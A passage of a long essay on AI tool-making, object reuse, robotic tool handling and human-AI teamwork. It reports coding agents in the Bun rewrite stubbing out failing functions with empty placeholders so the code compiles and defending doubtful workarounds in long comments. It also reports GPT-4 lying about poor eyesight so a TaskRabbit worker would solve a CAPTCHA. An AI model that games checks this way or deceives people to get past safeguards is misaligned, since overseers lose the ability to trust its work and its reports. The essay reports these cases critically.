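uses. If making it takes 40,000 tokens, using it 500 and solving each case directly 3,000, each use saves 2,500 tokens and the tool has paid for itself after 16 uses.

The token counts per use in this example are realistic, at least for puzzles. In Tam and colleagues' tests, the original model read and wrote about 3,400 tokens per question without tools, while the SMITH model needed about 760 with a tool. At that rate, a tool that took 40,000 tokens to make would also have to be used 16 times to save that many.

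Unreliability is one thing that can raise the number of uses a tool needs to break even. If the tool works only 80% of the time, and the agent notices each failure and solves the case directly, the average saving falls to 1,900 tokens and the tool needs 22 uses. If the agent doesn't notice the failures, token savings are a poor measure of the tool's value, because a wrong figure in a budget can do far more harm than the saved tokens are worth.

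The tool's description also uses tokens. Suppose it is 100 tokens long, the harness adds it to the context for every task, and one task in 20 needs the tool. That adds 2,000 tokens for each use, so the saving shrinks to 500 tokens and the tool needs 80 uses to break even. A library of such tools could easily use more tokens than it saves if there is no way to search it.

But 16 agents that each use the tool once justify making it just as well as one agent that uses it 16 times. Unlike a stone flake, a program doesn't wear out, and everyone can have a copy. A tool that isn't worth making for one agent can be well worth making for a thousand, as long as they can find it and trust it.

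Sometimes a tool is worth making even for a single use because the model can't solve the problem without it. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, showed this with a puzzle about a hidden circuit that turns a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The circuit is a list of terms. Each term has a switch and three of 12 data bits, and it's active only if the switch and all three bits are 1. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of terms are active and 0 otherwise.

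The model receives the first g terms and 32 rows with their outputs, and has to find the three data bits in the next term. For each row, it can work out which of the known terms are active and cancel their effect:

remainder = output ⊕ t₁ ⊕ t₂ ⊕ … ⊕ t_g

Each t is 1 if its term is active, and ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers choose rows in which the next term's switch is on and all later switches are off, so the remainder is 1 exactly when the three missing bits are all 1. The model has to find which of the 220 possible sets of three bits fits every row.

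The method stays the same as g increases, but there is more to calculate. With 15 known terms and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 puzzles out of 10 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6. With 255 known terms, Sol solved 1 out of 100 and Opus solved none, which is about what guessing would achieve. When they could write and run code, Sol solved 44 out of 50 and Opus solved 49, and overloaded servers caused four of Sol's six failures.

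The code let the models describe the calculation once and have a computer carry it out. It gave them no new information, since everything they needed was already in the context. In another test, Koplow and colleagues left a successful program in two smaller models' context but didn't let them run it on the next puzzle. Even with a correct method written down and several chances to revise, the models got fewer than 1% of their answers right.

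Koplow and colleagues designed the puzzle to require a long, exact calculation, the kind of work best suited to a program. Their models also wrote code for immediate use and didn't save it. But such a program would be an obvious thing to save, because it needs only new data to work on the next puzzle.

### Tools made at work

Puzzles and benchmarks don't show whether models make tools that people depend on. Anthropic's account of its own work, *When AI builds itself*, reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

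The figure counts lines of code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Merged code is closer to tool creation than a script that an agent runs and throws away, because other people and programs keep using the merged code. But a merged line may be a small correction to an existing tool, and the share doesn't measure how useful the code is. Anthropic also says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but admits that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

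Anthropic tests more directly whether Claude can improve a tool. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures are also self-reported, and Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much the original program could be improved. People chose the goal and the checks, but within those limits Claude greatly improved an existing tool.

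*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a much more detailed account of a single large project. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. The agents took 11 days, and he estimates that a small team would have needed a year.

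Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns in Zig into Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Other agents examined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded their findings in a table for the translating agents to consult. After a trial on three files, Sumner ran up to 64 agents at once. Each translated file went to two reviewing agents, whose only job was to find reasons it was wrong.

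The guide and the table are tools of a sort, because they store procedures and findings that some agents wrote and many others used. Across 1,448 files, they saved more work than they took to make. So within one project, agents can reuse tools that other agents made.

But Sumner often had to step in. Agents sharing a copy of the code soon began setting aside or discarding each other's unfinished changes, so he restricted the commands they could run. When he wanted all the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify doubtful workarounds, until he had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He usually corrected the instructions and let the agents redo the work, so his main contribution was designing and repairing the process.

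The project also had an unusually good way to detect mistakes. Bun's existing tests contain about a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the agents could run them on the new program. In two days, the agents reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23. A team inventing a new program would have no such tests to start from.

Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has run on the new version of Bun since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) checked his copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number that the project hadn't yet officially released, which supports the claim that the new version is in use. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that the model's work cost roughly $165,000 and that the new version fixes 128 bugs.

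The Bun project shows that agents can rebuild a large tool that many people use. It isn't evidence that they can invent one, since people had already decided what Bun should do and how it should be organised. We can also infer little from it about ordinary software projects, few of which have an AI company's budget or an engineer who knows the code as well as Sumner does.

Figures for software as a whole are less impressive. According to Anthropic, the code-hosting service GitHub recorded about a billion saved changes in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week. But in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% and releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If models were producing many useful new tools, we would expect downloads to rise.

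Public download figures leave out companies' internal tools and the small programs people have agents write for personal use. New software also takes time to gain users. Even so, the figures suggest that writing code was only one of the obstacles to making tools that other people use. Somebody still has to find a need, check that the program works, and persuade people to adopt it.

### Would an agent make a tool without being asked?

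People often complain that agents work through a repetitive job one item at a time, when a human would get bored and write a script. If that's true, agents' skill at making tools may matter less than the benchmarks suggest, because someone else has to notice the recurring need first.

The studies above don't really test this. The SMITH and Tool-Genesis models were told to make tools, and Sumner asked for his guide and table. In the circuit experiment, the strongest models wrote programs when they had a way to run them, which is some evidence against the complaint. But each program only had to solve the puzzle at hand, and an agent that readily writes code for its current task may never save it for reuse.

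Training does little to reward models for keeping their code. Developers usually score a model on whether it completes the current task, and sometimes on how many tokens it uses. An agent that spends 40,000 tokens on a tool for its first travel-budget question will look wasteful, even if the tool would save far more than that over the next year. On a smaller scale, Tam and colleagues report that their model never made several tools at once, and they suspect this was partly because their rewards didn't encourage it.

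Lack of memory is another obstacle. An agent that starts each job with an empty context can't detect that it is repeating yesterday's job unless the harness keeps records. A person in that position wouldn't write many scripts either. Even people with good memories fail to automate dull jobs, and plenty of them copy figures from one spreadsheet to another every week for years.

Researchers could fairly easily test how far the complaint is true. They could give an agent 50 similar jobs over several sessions, with a folder that persists between sessions and no mention of tools, and count how many functions it saves and later calls. If it saves none, they could add one line to its instructions about saving anything useful. A large improvement would suggest that agents lack the habit of making reusable tools more than the ability.

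### Do these tools accumulate?

Human technology grew powerful because people kept improvements and built on them. Model-made tools have some advantages here, because copying a program introduces no errors and a new model can use an old tool as soon as it reads the description. The SMITH experiments suggest that models can also use tools made by models of very different sizes and families.

Cumulative progress requires building on earlier tools as well as keeping them. SMITH kept up to 20 working tools for each type of problem during training, but the model wrote its tools from solved examples instead of improving earlier ones. Voyager came closer in 2023 because its more complicated programs called simpler ones it had already written. However, it did this within one video game, using a procedure its designers had built.

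Another possible example is an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, in which Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with others working in parallel. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, at a cost of around $18,000. The agents shared findings rather than tools, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't work as well on full-scale models. Still, the agents seem to have benefited from one another's results without a person deciding which ones to pass on.

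Models can already pass tools on to later models when those tools become part of ordinary software. Claude rewrote Bun, Claude Code runs on Bun, and later Claude models will work inside Claude Code. If one of them improves Bun, the next will start from the improved version. This resembles the ratchet in human culture, except that people have so far decided which changes to accept.

Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools with Claude's help than the company can pursue. An automated Claude reviewer therefore reads each proposed change before it's merged. When Anthropic checked past incidents on its website, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. This is useful because the company's engineers had missed those bugs, but a library that relied on the reviewer alone would have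 let the other two-thirds through.

Old tools also become a burden if nobody removes them. Suppose better models could solve a case directly with 1,000 tokens instead of 3,000. Each use of the 40,000-token tool would then save only 500 tokens, and a new tool like it would need 80 uses, instead of 16, to save as many tokens as it took to make. Some tools that helped an earlier model would only waste a later one's time, so an agent maintaining a library would have to retest its tools whenever a new model arrived.

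None of these cases involves agents improving a stock of tools through several generations of models without human intervention. But human tools also depend on teachers, editors, standards committees and customers to help decide which ones survive. People have had thousands of years to develop such institutions, and developers have been building the equivalent for agents for only a few years, so it's too early to conclude that agents couldn't make these decisions themselves.

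## Whether models can find new uses for objects and handle physical tools

The tools in those libraries are all programs, which suits a language model because it can write a program, run it and read the result. The psychologists who call models cultural technologies are more interested in physical objects, and they base part of their case on an experiment with household objects such as coffee cups and plant pots. Someone who needs to drive in a nail and has no hammer might use a rock. They have to see that the rock would work, then swing it well enough to hit the nail. Language models have become fairly good at seeing such uses, but swinging the rock takes a body, and the robots in published experiments are much clumsier than people.

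### The coffee cup and the plant pot

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, an early version of their paper on transmission and truth, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe problems in which the usual tool is missing. In one, you have a hot cup of coffee but no mug sleeve, and you can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid goes with coffee but won't protect your hand, and the succulent won't help either. The pot has nothing to do with coffee, but you can put the hot cup inside it and hold the pot.

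The psychologists also showed people the same objects and asked which went best with a mug sleeve. The right answer is the lid. A system that relies only on which things tend to appear together should do well on this question and badly on the other one.

The conference version of the study, *Discovering New Functions in Everyday Tools by Children, Adults and LLM’s*, included 42 children aged three to seven and 40 adults, while the early paper gives scores for 42 children and 30 adults. The children chose the object that would work 85.2% of the time and the adults 95.7%. When asked what goes together, the children scored 88.4% and the adults 84.9%.

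All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier. The early paper names GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude, Google's FLAN-T5 and the open model Bloomz. They matched objects almost as well as people did, but when the task called for something to hold the hot coffee, they tended to pick the lid again. In the published version, GPT-4 scored 83.3% on matching and 75.9% on finding a substitute, compared with 58.9% for GPT-3.5 on finding a substitute.

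Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for tool innovation, but their results don't strongly support this. As *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) points out, GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, who scored 10.5 points below the adults, yet Yiu and colleagues didn't conclude that children struggle with tool innovation. Even GPT-3.5 did better than the 33% expected from guessing among three objects.

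The task also leaves out much of what an inventor does. The psychologists had people choose an object because experiments with pipe cleaners had shown that young children find it hard to make a new tool. Someone with a hot cup in a real kitchen has to find a suitable object without a list of three that includes the answer.

### How a newer model did

In the 2025 conference paper *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado wrote 20 new problems of the same kind and made them harder by adding a second misleading object. In one problem, you have to keep warm without a jacket and can choose a bowl, boxer shorts, an umbrella or curtains. The curtains would keep you warm, while the boxer shorts and the umbrella are there because people associate them with jackets.

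A hundred British adults got 85.8% of these questions right. GPT-3.5 averaged 38.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, got about 73% when the researchers told it to answer with only an object's name, and 85.0% when they told it to assess each object before choosing.

The last figure is the fairest comparison with the human score, because people could think before they answered, whereas a model that must reply with a single object can't write out its reasoning first. But the figure comes from only ten runs through the questions, and the uncertainty is about six points either way, so GPT-4o could be slightly worse or slightly better than people.

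One problem was to sweep the floor without a broom, and the best object available was a wig. GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, objecting in its written assessments that a wig isn't a cleaning tool. GPT-4o chose it every time because the strands could work like bristles. Another problem was to carry water without a glass. GPT-3.5 wrote that a swimming cap is for keeping water out, but it usually failed to see that the same cap turned upside down would keep water in.

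Gjerde and colleagues call this ability compositional reasoning. The model has to split an object into properties, such as being waterproof or flexible, and work out which of them the job requires. This is close to what Osiurak and Heinke mean by technical reasoning. People may solve the problems differently. When the researchers asked participants how they had done it, 65% said they had pictured the objects, 23% that they had reasoned about properties, and 12% that they had used intuition.

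*Reasoning about Affordances*, a longer account of the same research, adds a second experiment with Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding more objects to choose from made the problems harder for both people and models. Showing the objects in pictures had little effect on the scores of people or GPT-4o but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

These results continue a long trend. In 2000, Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson found that people could easily tell that you can dry your feet with a shirt but not with a pair of glasses, while the statistical language models of the time couldn't. When Jones and colleagues repeated the study in 2022, GPT-3 showed moderate sensitivity to the difference. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did about as well as people on harder questions. The 2023 results described the models of that year reasonably well, but they were a poor basis for deciding what training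 on text can never achieve.

### Could they be remembering?

The answer might already be in a model's training data. The internet has plenty of camping advice and household tips, and somebody has surely written about wrapping themselves in a curtain.

Gjerde and colleagues guarded against this in two ways. They wrote the problems themselves, so the models couldn't have learned the answers from an earlier study. They also included objects that go with the missing tool, so a model that relied on association would tend to choose wrongly. These precautions work well against memorisation of a test, but less well if a model's training data described many unusual uses of objects. The researchers also put their problems online, so later models may have been trained on them.

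A model can legitimately rely on memory, just as a person who wraps up in a curtain relies on what they already know about thick cloth. The interesting case is a use that hardly anybody has described, where the model can remember the object's properties but has to work out the use. If models mostly recall uses they have read about, they should do much worse when the right use is rare.

### A test that people fail too

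In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) compared common and rare uses on a far larger scale. They had GPT-5.2 list the parts of about 3,800 household items and describe each part's physical properties and possible uses. A vacuum-cleaner bag, for example, can store things when empty and serve as a cushion when full. They then produced about 14,000 tasks by working backwards from a use to a problem it would solve and adding 3 to 12 other objects as distractions.

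The model reads the descriptions and has to name both the right object and the right part of it. For a taped box and a key, for instance, the right part is the key's serrated edge, which cuts the tape. The researchers tested ten models on all the tasks and gave a sample of 100 tasks to ten people with scientific or technical backgrounds.

| Who answered | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
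| Qwen3-32B (best model) | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% |
| Average of ten models | 51.5% | 19.1% |
| People (100 tasks) | 45.0% | 14.6% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that creative tool use is still a major challenge for current models. Judging by these numbers, it is for people too. The researchers think people did badly because they had to keep track of many objects, parts and properties from written descriptions. That's plausible, since most of us would find it easier to look around a kitchen than to read a list of everything in it.

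Many of the problems also probably have several decent answers. The researchers tried to prevent this by having a language model throw out any task where another part would work better. But GPT-5.2, which built the tasks, then agreed with the official answers only 18% of the time. The human participants read the argument for each official answer and rated its persuasiveness at 3.58 out of 5 on average, which is low for an answer key.

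The scores are still above chance. The household items have about seven parts each, so someone who picked an object and a part at random would be right at most 4% of the time.

The models did worse when the right use was rare, while people's performance depended less on how common the use was. This is some evidence that the models were remembering uses they had read about, but 100 tasks is a small sample to split this way, and the pattern didn't recur when the same group made a version with pictures.

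More worryingly, GPT-5.2 did worse when it had to ask for information. In the main test, the models got all the descriptions at once. In a variant with about 1,400 of the tasks, they had to request the description of one object at a time, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2% to 8.3%. It took fewer than three turns on average before answering. When it got both the object and the part wrong, it had looked at the right object only 8% of the time. A toddler playing with objects explores far more than this. However, the researchers didn't test people on this variant, so we don't know how many objects adults would have looked at.

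*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures to test whether models can find new uses for objects. Each of its 333 tasks has a computer-generated scene that the model can examine more closely, first by object and then by part. GPT-5.4 found the right part in 19.2% of tasks, and Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model without special training, did so in 24.0%. The researchers also trained a much smaller model on 868 other tasks, partly by showing it plausible wrong answers to reject. Its score rose from 15.6% to 41.7%, and the number of turns it needed per task fell from 19 to about 6.

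A fairly modest amount of training can more than double a model's score, which is evidence against the idea that this ability is out of reach. But some of the tasks raise doubts about what the training taught. In one, a metal towel hook is pressing into a bathroom wall, and the user wants something small to protect the paint. The official answer is the rubber pads on the ends of a shower-curtain rod. The untrained model suggested the towel, which the researchers marked wrong because a towel could bunch up or slip. Many people would still rather fold the towel than take down the shower rod. Since the training and test tasks came from the same collection of suggested uses, part of the improvement could come from learning the kinds of answers that collection tends to contain.

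### From choosing a tool to using it

All these tests end when the model names an object. In 2023, Mengdi Xu, Peide Huang and colleagues went further with RoboTool, a system in which GPT-4 chose the objects, planned the steps, calculated positions and wrote the code that moved a robot. A robot dog pushed a surfboard into the gap between two sofas and walked across it. A robot arm joined magnetic blocks into a stick and pressed a button it couldn't otherwise reach.

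These were clever solutions, and GPT-4 came up with using a surfboard as a bridge without being told to. But it received the objects' sizes and positions as text and numbers, and engineers had already given the robots their basic movements, so most of the physical skill came from outside the model.

The same year, Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs the robot's next movement. When asked for an object to use as an improvised hammer, RT-2 picked up a rock. In tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. But its developers acknowledged that training on web data had given the robot no new movements. It could only apply the movements in its robot training data to new things, and those movements did not include hammering with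 a rock.

Robots have since become much better with tools they have practised on. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot could make espresso on a professional machine for hours. It learned first from demonstrations, then from its own attempts, with people correcting some of its mistakes. On the hardest jobs, learning from its own attempts more than doubled the number it finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. Also in 2025, Haonan Chen and colleagues trained robots on videos of people using tools for jobs such as hammering a nail. These robots succeeded considerably more often than ones trained for the same time by remote control.

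We can't tell from a robot's practice with a coffee machine whether it could use a rock as a tool. To find out, researchers would have to give a robot a tool it had never held, for a job it had never done with any tool, and report how often it succeeded over many attempts. They would also need to test people with the same tools, because people are often bad with a new tool for the first few minutes.

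Models can also help robots by designing tools that suit them. In VLMgineer, a 2025 system by George Gao and colleagues, a model proposed tool shapes and the movements for using them, tested them in a physics simulator, and varied the ones that worked best. On a set of everyday tasks, its tools did better than existing human-made ones. This comes closer to invention than choosing an object from a list, but people chose the tasks and wrote the scoring rules, and simulated tools don't break in unexpected places as real ones can.

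### Why handling is hard

If a robot pushes a button with a 30-centimetre stick and the stick turns by two degrees in its grip, the tip moves by about a centimetre and may miss the button. A person would feel the stick turn and correct for it, usually without noticing. Fragaszy and Mangalam meant this when they wrote that a user feels the screw through the tip of the screwdriver.

The palm side of a human hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors, and people tighten their grip on a slipping object in less than a tenth of a second. Many robot models receive no touch data and rely on cameras, but the tool or gripper often blocks the camera's view of the place where the tool meets its target.

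Force causes further trouble. A stiff robot arm pressing on a hard surface behaves roughly like a spring, so the force is

F = k × x

where k is the stiffness and x is how far past the surface the arm is trying to go. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, an error of two millimetres produces 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag of flour. That is harmless on a table but enough to ruin a pencil drawing or crack an egg. Engineers can make the arm softer, but a soft arm is less accurate and may not push hard enough to turn a screw. People change the stiffness of their arms constantly, depending on the job.

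Speed matters for the same reason. The largest version of RT-2 produced only one to three movements a second, far too slow to catch a slipping knife. Later models can send dozens of commands a second, but they often plan a short burst of movements in advance, so they may still react late to something that happens during it.

Training data are also scarce. Language models learn from trillions of words that people had already written for other reasons, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard their fingers press when they open a tin. In 2023, robotics laboratories pooled their data in a collection called Open X-Embodiment, which had a little over a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. Much of this kind of data comes from people steering robots by remote control, so each hour of it takes at least an hour of someone's time. Videos of people are far more plentiful, but they don't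 record force, and a human hand can do things that a two-fingered gripper cannot.

Language models can struggle with physical tasks even when the tasks don't require dexterity. In 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings, had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner on tasks such as finding the butter and bringing it to someone who might have moved. The robot could already drive itself and had no fingers to control. The best model completed 40% of the work, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%. The models often lost track of where they were or failed to wait for the person to take the butter. Newer models may well do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that plans well needs only a good body to do physical work.

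### Other people's hands

An agent may not need a body of its own to get physical work done. Many people who would have trouble changing a tap can phone a plumber, and an agent that can send messages and spend money can do the same.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a safety test in which the model asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers helped the model with several of the steps, and the job only involved looking at a screen, though people often cite the test as proof that models can recruit humans.

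Better evidence comes from a small shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claude chose the stock, set prices and found suppliers, and it could ask people from Andon Labs to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. The physical work got done, but Claude ran the business poorly. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and at one point promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blazer. Newer models did much better in a second trial later that year. In both trials, the people who did the physical work had agreed in advance to help.

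Agents can also look for strangers to hire. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let them pay people for errands, but it attracted far more people offering to work than agents offering work. This is weak evidence that agents won't have trouble finding people willing to do physical tasks for them.

The people an agent hires take time, cost money, and may do the job badly or refuse. The agent also depends on what they tell it. To check whether a shelf is level, for example, it has to accept someone's answer or ask for a photograph.

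Automated equipment lets language models do some physical work without handling the tools themselves. In Coscientist, a system described by Daniil Boiko and colleagues in 2023, GPT-4 looked up how to carry out two well-known chemical reactions, wrote instructions for a machine that measures and mixes liquids, and produced the intended compounds. People moved the plates of liquid between machines but made none of the decisions. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project, in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making protein without living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds, and the cost of producing the protein fell by 40%. Staff still prepared and loaded the materials, and both companies had an interest in a good result.

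A laboratory like this suits a model because the machines already handle touch and force, though only for a narrow set of movements that wouldn't extend to a job like fixing a tap. Still, GPT-5 got real measurements after each round and used them to choose the next mixtures, much as the volunteers in Derex's experiment adjusted the weights on their wheel and watched how fast it rolled.

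## Whether a person with an AI does better than the AI alone

The staff at Ginkgo did useful work by loading GPT-5's materials, but Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to contribute more than that when they work with an AI. In experiments, human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone, though they should do at least as well if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that AI isn't more intelligent than people acting with its help.

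### When a person can safely defer

If copying the AI's answer costs nothing, and the person only sets it aside when their own is more likely to be right, the team can't do worse than the AI. When people aren't so careful, the result is

team accuracy = a + v × (h − s)

where a is the AI's accuracy over all cases and v is the share of cases in which the person overrides it and decides alone. In those cases, the person is right with probability h, and the AI would have been right with probability s.

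Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and its user overrides it in a fifth of cases. In those cases, the AI would have been right 80% of the time, but the user is right only 60% of the time. Together they are right 90% + 0.2 × (60% − 80%) = 86% of the time, so the AI would have done better alone. The user correctly picked out cases where the AI was weaker, since it is right 92.5% of the time in the rest, but did even worse in them than the AI would have.

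Checking also takes time. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each of a hundred cases and raises accuracy from 90% to 92% works five hours to prevent two mistakes. That time is well worth spending on prescriptions but not on sorting email.

The person's job also gets harder as the AI improves, because h has to exceed a higher s. Mistakes become rarer too, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people become less vigilant after seeing a lot of accurate output.

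### What happened in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Differences are given as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

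The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the team did better on average than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse on average than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One research group used the same experimental design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. If the AI's mistakes and the people's mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Combining their answers could therefore have improved accuracy considerably on both tasks, but it did so only for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect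 that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

Most of these experiments used older AI systems that bear little resemblance to ChatGPT. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. By October 2026 it included results from 420 papers. Teams of a person and an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the second figure means that a randomly chosen team result would beat a result from the better solo performer about 40% of the time.

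This is the best summary of the newer evidence, but only 54 of its 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and leaving out eight outliers shrinks the gap to −0.20. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, which are slow to appear, so many of the models were probably old when the analysis was done. It also doesn't separate the results by model, so it can't show whether people help the 2026 models less than they helped the 2023 ones.

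In some studies, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses, only slightly more than the 74% scored by doctors with only their usual references. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%.

Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems. When GPT-4o and two other models received the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, partly because they left out important details. The formula above doesn't cover this failure, because it applies only when the AI has as much information in the team as it does alone. But the comparison is a little unfair to the people, since real patients don't arrive with a written summary, so somebody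 has to describe the symptoms.

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks on their own projects when they used AI tools from early that year, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR's later data pointed towards a speedup, but the estimate was unreliable because some programmers were by then holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The original trial didn't test AI alone, so it shows only that working with an AI can slow people down without their noticing.

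Better-designed teams might do better. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams came out ahead more often when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most experiments gave people no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better teamwork when people got this feedback and worse teamwork when they didn't. Other differences between the experiments could explain this pattern, but it makes sense that people can't learn when to trust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong.

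### Chess

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer during the game. He had beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but with them he drew 3–3, because they removed his advantage in calculation.

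In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people enter with any combination of players and computers. Several grandmasters took part with computers, but the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with three computers. They were good at deciding which positions the programs should examine more deeply and which program to believe. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good way of using a computer could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used one badly.

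Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor say that people stopped being able to help chess programs around 2013, which may be slightly too early. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle chess event, human-computer teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. This count isn't strong evidence, because it doesn't account for who played whom, but it doesn't suggest that people had already stopped being useful.

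Freestyle events later became rare, so most of the evidence since then comes from correspondence chess. Its international federation allows players to use computers, and they have days for each move. Most games at the top level now end in draws. If some players were still much better than others at guiding their computers, we'd expect them to win more often. People may still contribute something, but there is very little left to add when programs play almost perfectly.

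The critics are therefore right about the direction, though the precise date they give is probably wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan don't dispute that people have little to add to AI in chess, but they attribute this to speed.

Speed is only part of the explanation. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a program that chose chess moves without searching ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. It had learned from positions scored by Stockfish, which does search ahead very quickly, so speed was important in producing its training data. But during a game it relied on recognising good positions, a kind of judgement that people had long hoped would remain their contribution.

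People could still improve a chess program's play for years after Deep Blue beat the world champion. Even if AI has caught up with the best people in a field, a person working with an AI may do better than either alone for quite a while.

### Forecasting elections and wars

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were especially confident that it wouldn't outperform teams of humans using simple automated tools. They argued that much of the error in these forecasts can't be eliminated, because the events depend partly on chance, and that good forecasters are already close to being as accurate as possible.

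A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It's the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is p and someone forecasts q, their expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the irreducible error, which is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance of happening. Someone who forecasts 60% will average 0.22, and it would take hundreds of similar questions to show that they do worse than a perfect forecaster.

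But p depends on what the forecaster knows. An election may look like a coin toss to someone who has only seen the polls, while someone with good data on turnout can justifiably put one candidate's chances at 80%. A program that finds more relevant information can therefore reduce an error that forecasters without that information could not.

The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room for improvement. But it argues that the apparent limit has kept moving here too. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed the best forecasters available. Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with unusually accurate records, and teams of them did better still.

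In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

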